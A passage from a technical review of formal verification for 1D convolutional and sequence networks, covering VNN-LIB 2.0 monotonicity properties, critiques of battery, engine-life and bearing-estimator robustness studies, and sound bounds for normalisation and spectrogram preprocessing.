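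For a ReLU network, the verifier can also avoid the second run by bounding the slope. In this example, the slope of f, wherever it exists, is s − 1, where s is 0 or 1 depending on the case of the ReLU, so it is never positive and f never rises. In a deep network this bound becomes loose too, because the verifier has to allow for every combination of cases that it cannot rule out.

### What VNN-LIB can express

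Most verifiers read properties from files in a format called VNN-LIB, which the annual competition has used since its second edition. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions that a counterexample must meet. To check that an estimate stays between 115 and 125, for example, the file sets limits on the inputs and specifies an output below 115 or above 125. If no values meet all these conditions, the property holds.

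Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB format assumes one network with one input and one output. It can express tolerances, output ranges and monotonicity with one end fixed, but not properties that compare two runs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) describe the usual workaround in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, which is to merge two copies of the network into one larger network before verification. They object that a solver given the merged network cannot share bounds between the copies, and that the file it verifies is no longer the file that runs in the product.

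Benchmark designers have had to work around the VNN-LIB format in other ways. In one competition benchmark, a network that steers a taxiing aircraft must stay close to a linear model of the network, so the permitted output depends on the input. According to Ladner and colleagues, the format's limits led the designers to add a connection that copies the inputs to the output.

Version 2.0 lets a file declare several networks and state that two of them are the same. Under its grammar, and after a line with the version number, the monotonicity property for the four-reading example looks like this:

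```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [4])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [4])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))

(assert (and (== X[0] 1.0) (== X[2] 4.0) (== X[3] 3.0)))
(assert (and (== V[0] 1.0) (== V[2] 4.0) (== V[3] 3.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.5) (<= V[1] 3.5)))
(assert (>= V[1] X[1]))
(assert (> W[0] Y[0]))
```

X and V are the two signals, and Y and W are their respective estimates. The next-to-last line makes the second reading at least as high in V as in X, and the last line requires a higher estimate. The file declares f and g equal, so a solver can use constraints that link the two copies, such as the one on ReLU outputs above.

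The new version also covers networks with several inputs or outputs and gives access to values in hidden layers. Every declaration has a number type, such as float32. Version 1.0 did not include number types, so a user could not specify whether a proof should be about exact real numbers or the rounded arithmetic of the deployed network. Roy and colleagues also formally define the language's meaning and check the definitions for consistency in the Agda theorem prover. Earlier tools each had their own parser and accepted slightly different files.

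In the 2026 competition, every benchmark in the main track came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in version 2.0. One of the four tests monotonicity on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. The property is violated in all 50 of its problems. Four tools found counterexamples for all 50, and a fifth, CORA, found them for 47. The benchmark therefore shows that tools can read such properties and search for pairs of signals, but it doesn't test whether they can prove monotonicity.

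An older benchmark, NN4Sys, provides better evidence for proofs. Its networks perform tasks inside computer systems, such as choosing the quality of a video stream, and their layers include 1D convolutions. Its properties limit the prediction error and, for two of the three kinds of network, require a larger output for a larger input. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties, while NNV proved 31. Since the benchmark also exists in version 1.0, its designers presumably combined the two runs needed to compare a smaller and a larger input into one network.

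### Battery charge and engine life

The 2023 study by Pal and colleagues is still the most detailed published attempt to certify numerical estimates from 1D CNNs. It predates NNV3 and the current competition tools, so its runtimes are out of date. The percentages it uses to measure robustness can easily mislead.

The battery network takes five channels (voltage, current, temperature, average voltage and average current) and estimates the charge of a 3 Ah lithium-ion cell. It was trained on one recording of a driving cycle at 25 °C and tested on data from the same kind of cell at −10 °C. The engine data come from C-MAPSS, a simulation of turbofan engines wearing out. Pal and colleagues kept the 17 of 26 recorded columns that vary enough to be useful, and they tested the network on engine 52 of the test set. For each network, they took 100 consecutive windows of 30 steps, added a bounded disturbance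 to each, and used star sets to compute the range of the last estimate.

They report two percentages. Percentage sample robustness (PR) counts the windows whose computed range lies entirely inside the allowed range:

PR = (N_robust / N_total) × 100%

Percentage overlap robustness (POR) gives partial credit. For window i, let E(i) be the computed range and A(i) the allowed one. Then

PO(i) = length of the overlap of E(i) and A(i) / length of E(i)

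POR = (PO(1) + … + PO(N_total)) / N_total × 100%

The paper's worked example has five time steps with overlaps of 2/2, 3/4, 3/5, 4/6 and 4/4, which give a POR of 80.33%. Only the first and last ranges lie fully inside the allowed ones, so PR should be 40%. The paper lists these two steps as the robust ones but reports a PR of 60%, based on a count of three.

POR is never lower than PR, because every robust window contributes a full 1 to the sum. Pal and colleagues treat the higher POR values as a finding and say that POR captures the relation between the two ranges more accurately. But a POR of 74% does not mean that 74% of the permitted disturbances are harmless, because the outputs need not spread evenly over the range and part of the range may be unreachable. POR also doesn't measure how far the estimate can fall outside the allowed range. If the allowed range is 115 to 125 cycles, computed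 ranges of 124 to 126 and 115 to 135 both overlap it by half, but the first exceeds the upper limit by 1 cycle and the second by 10.

For the battery, the allowed range was 5% either side of the actual charge. The table gives the results for three of the noise levels, as percentages of the mean.

| Noise on | Noise level | PR | POR | Seconds per window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, last step | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |
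| One channel, all steps | 1%, 2.5%, 5% | 100% | 100% | 21 |
| All channels, last step | 1% | 100% | 100% | 0.8 |
| All channels, last step | 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 0.8 |
| All channels, last step | 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 0.9 |
| All channels, all steps | 1% | 100% | 100% | 36 |
| All channels, all steps | 2.5% | 0% | 73.87% | 59 |
| All channels, all steps | 5% | 0% | 35.95% | 92 |

Every window stayed within tolerance, even with 10% noise, when the noise was on channel 3 alone. That channel is temperature if the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the inputs. A proof for temperature does not cover voltage, which probably matters more to the estimate.

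With noise on all channels, full compliance fell from 100% at 1% noise to 0% at 2.5%, but the overlap figures suggest that the computed ranges widened gradually. If each computed range encloses the allowed one, an overlap of 73.87% means that the computed range is about 1.35 times as wide as the allowed one, and 35.95% means about 2.8 times. The width roughly doubles when the noise doubles, as it would for a nearly linear network. At 1% noise, the computed ranges would therefore be about half as wide as the allowed ones. All 100 windows probably crossed the limit at about the same noise level, between 1% and 2%. A plot of the computed width against the noise would have shown this directly.

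Despite the 0% result, the network's outputs may still stay within the allowed ranges on some windows. The computed output ranges are over-approximations that overlap the allowed ranges, so the correct verdict for those windows is "unknown" until somebody finds a counterexample.

Noise on all 30 steps gives the same percentages, to two decimal places, as noise on the last step alone. Pal and colleagues suggest that the last step has the most significant effect. For the figures to agree this closely, either the other 29 steps must have almost no effect on the final estimate, or the computation must have failed to capture their effect. If the first explanation is right, the network hardly uses its window and gets whatever history it needs from the average voltage and current.

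The extra steps still made the runtime much longer. On one channel, increasing the number of free variables from 1 to 30 raised it from about 0.7 to 21 seconds, a factor of 30. The paper's text describes this as "almost three times longer", but its table contradicts this.

### Inaccuracy counted as fragility

For the engine, the allowed range was 10 cycles either side of the actual remaining life. Each cell gives PR, then POR, in percent.

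| Noise on | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel, last step | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13 |
| One channel, all steps | 13 / 13.31 | 12 / 13.13 | 8 / 12.64 |
| All channels, last step | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13 | 13 / 13 |

The 13% robustness reflects the network's inaccurate estimates rather than sensitivity to a little noise. In the rows for the last step, PR and POR are both 13, so only the 13 robust windows have computed ranges that overlap the allowed range. The computed range always contains the undisturbed estimate, so for the other 87 windows the estimate is off by more than 10 cycles even without noise. Pal and colleagues concede that the network does not follow the actual remaining life well.

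Only the middle row shows sensitivity to noise. The network is accurate on 13 windows, and the number the verifier could prove robust falls from 13 to 8 (62%) at the highest noise level. It would have been clearer to report separately how many windows the network gets right without noise and how many of those remain provably right with it. Even then, an inaccurate estimate leaves less room for noise. If the network is 8 cycles too high on a window and the tolerance is 10, noise can add only 2 more.

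The noise levels are uncertain. The text gives them as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the mean, while the results table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%. A robustness proof applies to a particular set of disturbances, so a five- to tenfold discrepancy in the size of that set puts the result in doubt. The tolerance for the battery is also ambiguous. At 40% charge, "±5% around the actual SOC value" could mean 35% to 45% or 38% to 42%.

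For both networks, Pal and colleagues replace negative lower bounds with zero, since a negative charge or remaining life has no meaning. This is harmless if the deployed system also clips its output at zero; otherwise, the proof applies to a slightly different system.

On the engine network, verification with noise on one channel, which gives 30 free variables, took 33 to 108 seconds per window. Pal and colleagues left out noise on all 17 channels, which gives 17 times as many variables, because it required too much computation. If runtime grew only in proportion to the number of variables, 100 windows would have taken 16 to 51 hours on their computer, and star-set runtimes can grow faster than that.

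Both percentages are labelled "global robustness", but they are averages over 100 local results, whereas a global property usually means one that holds for every possible input. The 100 windows are also not independent samples. If each starts one step after the previous one, they span only 129 time steps from one battery test or one engine. They provide little evidence about the same battery at a different charge level, and none about a different engine.

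The study's check of monotonicity is even weaker. Pal and colleagues fitted a straight line through the bounds on remaining life from successive windows and took its downward slope as a guarantee that the estimate decreases. But a fitted line can slope downward even when the estimate sometimes rises. The estimates 100, 96, 99, 92 and 90 have a fitted slope of −2.4 per step, although the third is higher than the second. Strictly falling bounds would not guarantee a decrease either. If the range is 90 to 100 for one window and 88 to 98 for the next, the estimate can still rise from 91 to 97. A proof requires either an upper bound for the later window that is no higher than the lower bound for the earlier one, or a joint calculation that keeps the shared noise equal in both windows.

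Even a correct proof of this kind would show only that the estimate falls as one engine ages. The monotonicity property above is that the estimate falls when a reading gets worse and everything else stays the same, and a network could have one property without the other.

### The Collins Aerospace benchmark

Properties of this kind matter to aviation regulators. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace published ForMuLA, a report on how formal methods, which include neural network verification, could support the approval of machine learning in aircraft. According to EASA, their joint project addressed objectives in its "learning assurance" framework, which include the stability of a trained model.

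The example in ForMuLA is a CNN that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The project verified properties including stability, robustness and monotonicity, checked data quality statistically, and assessed scalability (Collins Aerospace, 2023). EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that verification can provide evidence for some certification objectives, but that the tools need further development before they can handle machine-learning applications, and that models with many inputs need more research. The report recommends no particular tool.

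Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, turned the bearing estimator into a public test for verifiers, with trained networks, test data and a procedure that generates properties. The three CNNs in the competition come from this work. They have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, contain only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs, and differ in the number of filters and the size of the window. The 62 problems cover three kinds of property:

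| Property | What varies | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings, by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays within a tolerance |
| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction, by 5% to 20% | The estimate moves in the right direction |
| If-then | Readings lie anywhere in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

A script generates the robustness and monotonicity properties around randomly chosen test windows. The benchmark has existed in the old format since 2022, with unmerged networks, so its monotonicity problems must be the simpler kind, which keeps the recorded window fixed. The if-then properties do not start from a window, and their difficulty depends on how wide the ranges are.

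The robustness problems are easier than the network sizes suggest because at most 16 of the 400 or more readings change, so a star set needs at most 16 free variables for the input. A sensor that is noisy at every step would need far more, and the case that Pal and colleagues gave up on had more still, with 510 variables.

### Conflicting counts of violations

Tumlin and colleagues, quoted earlier, report that NNV3 proved 10 properties on this benchmark, found 47 violated and left 5 unknown. The 2026 competition results, which Ladner and colleagues give for each tool, are very different.

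| Tool | Proved | Violated | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, NNV, n2v, PyRAT and Vibecheck (each) | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| CORA | 45 | 0 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1 | 17 | 44 |
| Agate | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| NNV3 in the study by Tumlin and colleagues | 10 | 47 | 5 |
| MathWorks library in the same study | 10 | 47 | 5 |

If both used the same 62 problems, the two sets of results cannot both be right. The competition could have confirmed at most 17 of the 47 violations, so at least 30 properties would be reported as violated in one set of results and proved in the other, with NNV results on both sides of the disagreement.

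The competition's figures are much more likely to be correct. The organisers ran each network on the submitted counterexamples and found that 17 properties failed. Eight tools, using several different methods, reported proofs for the other 45. A tool would have lost 150 points for each wrong proof if any entrant had found a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which only searches for extreme outputs, found only the same 17 violations. Agate also flagged 17 properties as violated, but a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

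The eight tools agree, but their results are not fully independent, because some share methods and four come from two universities (NNV and n2v from Vanderbilt, nnenum and Vibecheck from Stony Brook). Vibecheck was developed over two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. It came second overall in the competition and solved all 62 of these problems without a penalty.

Tumlin and colleagues do not comment on the difference. In the competition, NNV ran a different sequence of methods, with a tighter analysis of properties that the quicker methods left open. This could explain how an "unknown" became "proved", but not how a "violated" did, because a genuine counterexample rules out a proof. The two tools in the study also gave identical counts despite using different methods. A likely cause is therefore a step that both runs shared, such as the way the script loaded the networks or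 read the specifications. Until someone reruns the study, its figures are a poor guide to these networks, and its comparison of stars with intervals on this benchmark is even less informative than it seemed.

The competition's runtimes give context for the ForMuLA conclusion. The benchmark allows six hours in total, but PyRAT took at most 1.34 seconds per problem and NNV at most 12.9. Verification is now routine for CNNs of this size with a few uncertain readings. These results do not address EASA's concern about models with many inputs, because most inputs in the robustness problems are fixed. CORA took 20 seconds to prove one property, compared with 0.4 for nearly all its other proofs. That property is also the only one SobolBox reported as proved, after 994 seconds of sampling.

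### What a violation says

Seventeen violations out of 62 is 27%, and 47 would have been 76%. The benchmark is meant to test verifiers, and a good test needs both properties that hold and properties that fail. Harsher ranges would raise the share of violations without any change to the networks, so neither percentage is a failure rate for the bearing estimator.

The meaning of a violation depends on the property. A robustness problem may allow 16 readings to shift by 40%. If the readings are vibration levels, a change that large could be a sign of real wear, and a useful estimator should respond to it, so the counterexample may show that the specification is too strict. A violation found with a 5% shift in two readings would be much harder to excuse.

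A monotonicity violation is clearer evidence of a network error, because a bearing that vibrates more should not be predicted to last longer. But the strict property also fails if the estimate rises by a thousandth of a cycle, which is too small to matter for maintenance planning. Requiring only that f(x′) ≤ f(x) + τ, where τ is a small tolerance, separates these harmless increases from real errors. The engineer also has to be sure which way the estimate should move when a reading rises. A higher temperature may be caused by wear or just by hot weather, and if the network receives both kinds of reading, a lower estimate may be correct for one and not for the other.

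The ranges let each reading vary independently, so a violation of an if-then specification can occur at a combination of readings that no bearing produces. The network has no training data for such combinations, and its output there is close to arbitrary. The verifier's counterexample is a concrete signal, so an engineer can plot it and judge whether it could occur. If it could, the network needs more training data from that region. Otherwise, the specification needs constraints that relate the readings to each other.

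For any of these properties, reporting only the number of violations discards most of what the verifier has computed. The bounds on a numerical output show how far the estimate can move, and repeating the proof with larger and smaller shifts finds the largest shift for which the property still holds. A statement such as "a 10% error in these four readings changes the estimate by at most 6 cycles" is much more useful to a maintenance planner than "violated at 40%".

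## Normalisation, padding and spectrograms before the network

Engineers need guarantees about sensor readings, but a network rarely receives the readings as the sensor delivers them. A program first rescales the signal, pads it to a fixed length or converts it into a spectrogram. The guarantee has to cover this whole chain. With ω for the preprocessing and f for the network, local robustness of a classifier becomes

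for every x′ in X: argmax f(ω(x′)) = argmax f(ω(x))

where X is a set of raw signals. How hard this is to prove depends largely on ω.

### Fixed scaling

Scaling with constants is the easy case. An engineer computes a mean m(c) and a spread s(c) for each channel once, from the training data, and the system feeds (x(c, t) − m(c)) / s(c) to the network. A verifier can treat this fixed rescaling as one more layer without losing precision, as it can with batch normalisation after training.

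One can also merge the scaling into the first convolution by dividing that layer's weights by s(c) and adjusting its biases. If the system pads with zeros after scaling, the merged layer has to pad with m(c) instead, because a scaled value of 0 corresponds to a raw reading of m(c).

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes a specification tool that adds the scaling automatically. For the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, users state a property in physical units and supply the scaling formula, and the tool writes a network file that includes the scaling. The verifier PyRAT returned the same verdicts on these files as on the originals. Without such a step, the limits an expert states differ from the numbers the verifier checks, a mismatch called the "embedding gap". A small gap remains with CAISAR because it writes specifications in double precision, while the ACAS Xu networks compute in single precision.

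### Statistics that depend on the disturbance

Many time-series classifiers, including the one at CERN, instead normalise each window by its own statistics:

N(x)(t) = (x(t) − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here μ(x) is the mean of one channel over the window, and σ(x) is its standard deviation, the square root of the mean squared distance from μ(x). The window (1, 2, 3) has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.82, so it normalises to (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

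This normalisation has one advantage for verification, which is that adding a constant to every reading of a channel, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves N(x) unchanged. A sensor with a constant offset or the wrong gain therefore cannot change the output, and proving this does not require a verifier.

Other disturbances become harder to handle, because they change μ and σ as well as the readings. If the middle reading is 2 + a, the normalised window is

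(−3 − a, 2a, 3 − a) / √(6 + 2a²)

At a = 0.5 this gives (−1.37, 0.39, 0.98), so one wrong reading has changed all three values. Normalisation spreads a glitch to every position in the window, whereas in a network without it, a glitch affects only the outputs whose receptive field includes it. As a varies, the normalised windows follow a curve, which no single star set can represent exactly.

A verifier therefore has to bound a square, a square root and a division. The table shows the result for |a| up to 0.5.

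| | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | −1.37 to −0.98 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.98 to 1.37 |
| Linear up to the mean, then intervals | −1.71 to −0.86 | −0.49 to 0.49 | 0.86 to 1.71 |
| Intervals throughout | −1.71 to −0.81 | −0.98 to 0.98 | 0.81 to 1.71 |

Subtracting the mean is linear, so star sets and linear bounds handle it exactly. Plain intervals lose precision because they ignore that the mean includes the reading it is subtracted from. Dividing by the standard deviation causes the most trouble when a window is nearly constant. The standard deviation is then close to zero, so a little noise can change the normalised values a lot, and if the noise could flatten the window completely, the formula would divide by zero.

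Padding is much easier to handle. The CERN system normalises a window, then adds zeros on the left until it has 630 steps. These zeros never change, so a verifier gives them a noise limit of 0 and has fewer free variables. The order matters because zeros added before normalisation would be included in the mean and standard deviation.

### Inputs that no signal can produce

Putting a noise box around the window after normalisation is simpler, but the box then contains inputs that no raw window can produce. For example, changing the middle value of (−1.22, 0, 1.22) to 0.1 raises the mean to about 0.03, while every normalised window has a mean of 0.

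Fink and colleagues prove that, for any window in which every channel varies and any ε above 0, the box of radius ε around the normalised window contains a point that the preprocessing cannot produce from any signal. The proof generalises the example. Normalisation gives each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and padding does not alter the unpadded part, so changing one unpadded value by less than ε breaks the condition on the mean. Almost all points in the box are of this kind, because a point picked at random from it meets both conditions with probability zero.

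As with any input set that is too large, the impossible points make a proof harder to find but do not weaken it. A more serious fault, which the proposition does not address, is that the box can also leave out inputs that do occur. Suppose each reading in (1, 2, 3) can be wrong by 0.1, which is 0.12 standard deviations. The raw window could then be (0.9, 2.1, 2.9), whose middle value normalises to 0.16. A proof for the box of radius 0.12 around the normalised values of (1, 2, 3) would not cover this window, because the middle value there is 0.

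### The CERN classifier under attack

Fink and colleagues measured how much such shortcuts distort a robustness estimate. Without disturbances, the CERN network classifies 93.9% of the 296 test windows correctly.

The layer in front of the network that adds shared and separate noise also recomputes the mean and standard deviation of the disturbed window and keeps the padding at zero. An ordinary attack tool can therefore compute gradients through the real preprocessing. The attack was projected gradient descent, which steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss and moves back whenever it leaves the permitted set. The limits were again 0.10 standard deviations for shared noise and 0.02 for separate noise.

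Robust accuracy is the share of windows for which the attack finds no allowed signal that changes the class. Fink and colleagues measured it first from the attack tool's output, then again after rebuilding each supposed counterexample as a raw signal and running it through the deployed pipeline.

| What the attack assumed | Tool | As reported | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model of noise and preprocessing | Foolbox | 0.794 | 0.794 |
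| Full model of noise and preprocessing | ART | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Mean and standard deviation frozen at their undisturbed values | ART | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| Padding open to disturbance | ART | 0.716 | 0.919 |
| One noise limit for all readings, preprocessing respected | Foolbox | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| One noise limit for all readings, preprocessing ignored | Foolbox | 0.095 | 0.767 |

In the crudest setting, the tool reported counterexamples for 268 of the 296 windows, which would have made the classifier look nearly worthless, but the check confirmed only 69 of them.

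The checked figures can instead overestimate robustness. When ART could disturb the padding, it found 24 genuine counterexamples, half as many as the 48 it found with the full model, because its search covered changes that the pipeline undoes. The resulting robust accuracy of 0.919 is therefore too high, even though every counterexample behind it is real. Checking the results afterwards does not replace modelling the preprocessing during the search.

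Oddly, the crudest attack, at 0.767 after the check, found more counterexamples than the full model did with the same tool. Fink and colleagues describe the check as covering the padding and each channel's noise limit. It probably does not enforce the split into shared and separate noise, because all the signals from the single-limit box passed it, and most of them should violate that split. If so, the last two rows of the table cover a larger set of disturbances than the first row.

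Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on adversarial signals, which they generated as training went on.

| Shared and separate noise limits | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.794 | 0.862 |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 0.392 | 0.578 |

Accuracy without disturbances rose from 0.939 to 0.943, which is one more correctly classified window out of 296. The extra training did no harm there, but the gain is too small to show that it helped.

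These results all come from attacks, not proofs. At the largest noise limits, at least 42% of the windows are not robust even after fine-tuning. The network was fine-tuned against the same kind of attack that was used to test it, so a different attack might find more non-robust windows.

Fink and colleagues did not attempt formal verification because their front layer uses a variance, a square root and a division, which typically need bounds written for the particular verifier. The layer can be exported in the standard file formats that verifiers read, but a verifier also needs a sound way to bound every operation in the file. Fink and colleagues leave developing these bounds to future work.

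### Sound bounds on the same formula

Such bounds exist for transformers, the networks behind language models. Transformers contain layer normalisation, which applies the same formula to the list of numbers that represents one word instead of to the readings of one window.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) was an early attempt to bound the normalised value (x(t) − μ)/σ. Linear bounds on a quotient x/y are awkward to derive directly, because the largest gap between the quotient and a plane can lie inside the permitted region instead of at a corner. The method therefore bounds 1/y first and then the product of x and 1/y. The resulting bounds were sound but very loose. When x(t) − μ can be either negative or positive, the linear lower bound on its square is zero. If this happens at many positions, the lower bound on σ becomes small and the upper bound on the quotient becomes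 large.

The remedy was to subtract the mean but skip the division. The accuracy of a one-layer classifier of restaurant reviews fell from 91.7% to 91.5%. The certified noise limit for one word rose from an average of 0.17% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the classification to 27%. That distance also shrank about twentyfold, so the two networks differ in more than how easy they are to verify, but this is far too small a change to account for the whole gain in precision.

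Six years later, the division still rules out exact methods that work in linear arithmetic. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) uses an exact solver for small ReLU networks and switches to CROWN-style linear bounds for a transformer with layer normalisation. To show how loose these bounds are, it reports each certified noise limit next to the smallest disturbance that made an attack succeed. The true limit lies between the two. A study of the CERN classifier could report its results in the same way. Some current tools can thus handle the operations that stopped Fink and colleagues, but nobody has measured how tight the bounds would be on a window of sensor readings.

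*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on normalised values that holds however large the disturbance is. If d values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, none of them can exceed √(d − 1) in absolute value. If one value is z, the other d − 1 values must add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). All d squares add up to d, so z² + z²/(d − 1) ≤ d, which gives z² ≤ d − 1.

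With three readings, the limit is √2, or about 1.41. It raises the lower end of the computed range for the example's first value from −1.71 to −1.41, close to the true −1.37. With 630 readings, the limit is about 25. Only a single spike in an otherwise flat window can reach that, and ordinary windows stay far below it. The limit helps Zhang and colleagues because they apply it deep inside a transformer, where it stops errors from accumulating from layer to layer. When normalisation comes before a CNN, no errors have accumulated yet.

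A more useful limit for small noise comes from the triangle inequality, which standard deviations obey. If no reading moves by more than r, the standard deviation σ cannot change by more than r. In the main CERN experiments, r is 0.12 standard deviations, so σ stays between 0.88 and 1.12 times its recorded value.

In a ReLU network with one input channel, a range for σ is nearly all that a verifier needs, because the division can be removed exactly. If v is the window minus its mean, then for any positive σ

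σ · ReLU(w·v/σ + b) = ReLU(w·v + b·σ)

Applied layer by layer, this lets one leave the input undivided and multiply every bias by σ instead. All the scores are then σ times as large, so the predicted class is unchanged. The verifier treats σ as one extra input with a known range, and the rest is an ordinary ReLU network. Letting σ vary independently of the readings loses a little precision. The CERN network has two channels with different standard deviations, so the ratio of those deviations would remain and still need a bound.

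### From a waveform to a spectrogram

Audio networks often read a spectrogram, a table of how much energy a sound has in each frequency band at each moment. *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation* (2026), which deals with recognising sirens, describes the usual recipe. The program cuts the waveform into overlapping frames and applies a Fourier transform to each, which gives a strength X(k, t) for every frequency k in frame t. It then combines the frequencies into bands spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them, the Mel bands, and takes the logarithm:

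S(m, t) = log( Σ H(m, k)·|X(k, t)|² + ε )

The sum runs over all frequencies, H(m, k) is the weight of frequency k in band m, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm's argument away from zero. A CNN can treat the result as an image, or as a time series with one channel per band.

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked out sound bounds for this recipe. They regrouped it into four stages:

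1. Multiply each frame by a fixed matrix, which covers some initial filtering and the Fourier transform, with real and imaginary parts kept separate.
2. Square every entry.
3. Multiply by a second fixed matrix, which adds the two parts and forms the Mel bands.
4. Take the logarithm of every entry.

The first and third stages are linear. The first applies the same matrix to frames taken at regular intervals, so it is a 1D convolution whose kernel size is the frame length and whose stride is the distance between frame starts. A verifier for 1D CNNs can already process this stage, and only the square and the logarithm are new operations.

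Both are smooth curves, and two parallel lines enclose each of them. For a value y between l and u,

(l + u)·y − (l + u)²/4 ≤ y² ≤ (l + u)·y − l·u

On the range [l, u], the upper bound on x² is the line joining the ends of the curve, and the lower bound is the tangent at the midpoint. The gap between them is (u − l)²/4, so doubling the width of the range quadruples the gap. For the logarithm, the line joining the ends is the lower bound and the tangent at the midpoint is the upper bound.

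The lower bound used for the squaring step can make the logarithm step impossible. If y lies between −1 and 3, the lower line for y² is 2y − 1, which falls to −3 at y = −1, and a negative number has no real logarithm. Ryou and colleagues therefore replace the line with a flatter one, or with zero, wherever it would become negative. Quiet bands remain difficult because noise that is negligible in a loud band can shift a quiet one across most of its range. Raising a band's energy from 0.0001 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 4.6, while the same increase starting from 1 changes it by 0.01.

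Ryou and colleagues' verifier handled recurrent networks. They first tested it on recordings of spoken digits, using a network with 83.6% accuracy. The preprocessing used ten Mel bands and frames of 256 samples, with a new frame starting every 200 samples. They took the first 100 correctly classified recordings and let every sample of the waveform vary. They then replaced the linear bounds on the square and the logarithm with plain intervals to see how much the linear bounds contributed.

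| Noise relative to the loudest sample | Proved with linear bounds | Proved with intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Linear bounds help because they record which samples each spectrogram entry depends on. Consecutive frames share 56 samples, and every frequency in a frame depends on all 256 of its samples, so many effects cancel when the verifier writes the bounds in terms of the waveform. Intervals lose these dependencies before the first layer of the network.

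At −80 dB, the noise in these proofs reaches only a ten-thousandth of the loudest sample. In a second test, with 35 spoken words, the verifier succeeded on 75% of recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Ordinary 16-bit audio has steps of 1/32,768 of full scale, so noise at −100 dB is at most a third of one step, and a proof at that level covers no 16-bit recording except the original.

Everything before the network carries over to CNNs. The bounds on the square and the logarithm do not depend on what follows, and they feed linear bounds of the DeepPoly type, which already works for convolutions. The percentages do not apply to CNNs, because they include looseness from the recurrent layers. A CNN would avoid that looseness but add its own from unstable ReLUs.

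*Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) adds noise to extracted features, such as the centre and slope of the Mel spectrum over time, and verifies only the network, leaving out the front end that computes those features. Of 300 recordings of synthetic noise, it reports 80% as robust when the features at all time steps can shift by 50% of their mean, and 8% when they can shift by 90%. These figures do not show how much noise a microphone can pick up before the features shift that far.

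The results also rely on the claim that multiplying two star sets entry by entry gives another star set, which is false in general. For example, if one set contains all pairs (a, 1 − a) and the other all pairs (b, 1 − b), with a and b between 0 and 1, their products include (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not the midpoint (0.5, 0.5). A star set always contains the midpoint of any two of its points. Normalisation has the same problem, because dividing by an uncertain σ means multiplying by an uncertain 1/σ.

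Statistical methods use sampling, so they do not need to bound the front end. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used this approach to certify an audio classifier against changes in volume.

### Changing the pipeline or writing new bounds

If the system can still be changed, changing its normalisation is easier than building a better verifier. The simplest change is to replace per-window statistics with fixed ones, but the network then loses its invariance to offsets and gain errors, which may have been the reason for normalising each window. Subtracting the window's own mean and dividing by a fixed spread is still linear, and constant offsets still cancel exactly. Only gain errors then need a proof, and each channel's gain adds a single free variable.

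The normalisation statistics could also come from a calibration stretch recorded before the window. They are then constants in the proof, which assumes that this stretch was free of disturbances.

Another option is to choose a normalisation made of operations that solvers support. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) compared linear and quadratic normalisation in transformers for lane-departure warnings, and encoded the networks exactly. Even for a one-layer transformer with linear normalisation and only the last time step disturbed, the solver had to handle about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables, though not all of these come from the normalisation.

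Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, tried a piecewise-linear normalisation layer in a small language model. The verifier found no violations but returned "unknown" on both test tasks at all four noise levels, because in half of the inputs even the smallest disturbance could cross from one linear piece to the next. After Somani removed the normalisation and retrained the model, the verifier proved robustness at every level. In a model the size of GPT-2, removing all 25 normalisation layers raised the loss on held-out text from 3.197 to 3.206, a smaller increase than the piecewise-linear layer caused. It is uncertain whether removal would work as well in a sensor network, because its raw inputs can differ in scale between installations.

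An audio network can read the waveform directly. *Ultra-Low Power Keyword Spotting at the Edge* (2021) did this with a 1D CNN to save energy, because computing the spectral features can take more than twice as much power as running the network. The verifier then doesn't have to handle the square and logarithm used to compute a spectrogram, but the network has to learn its own filters. That probably takes more layers, each adding ReLUs that may be unstable.

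If the pipeline has to stay as it is, the verifier needs custom bounds. These leave the product unchanged but take expert work, and one mistake in a formula can lead to false properties being reported as proved. Software can now do part of this work. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents a tool that checks whether the bounds for an operation are sound in every possible network, using a small symbolic network that represents them all. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025), GPT-5 wrote the bounds. They were as precise as hand-written bounds where those existed, and they also covered nonlinear operations that had no published bounds.

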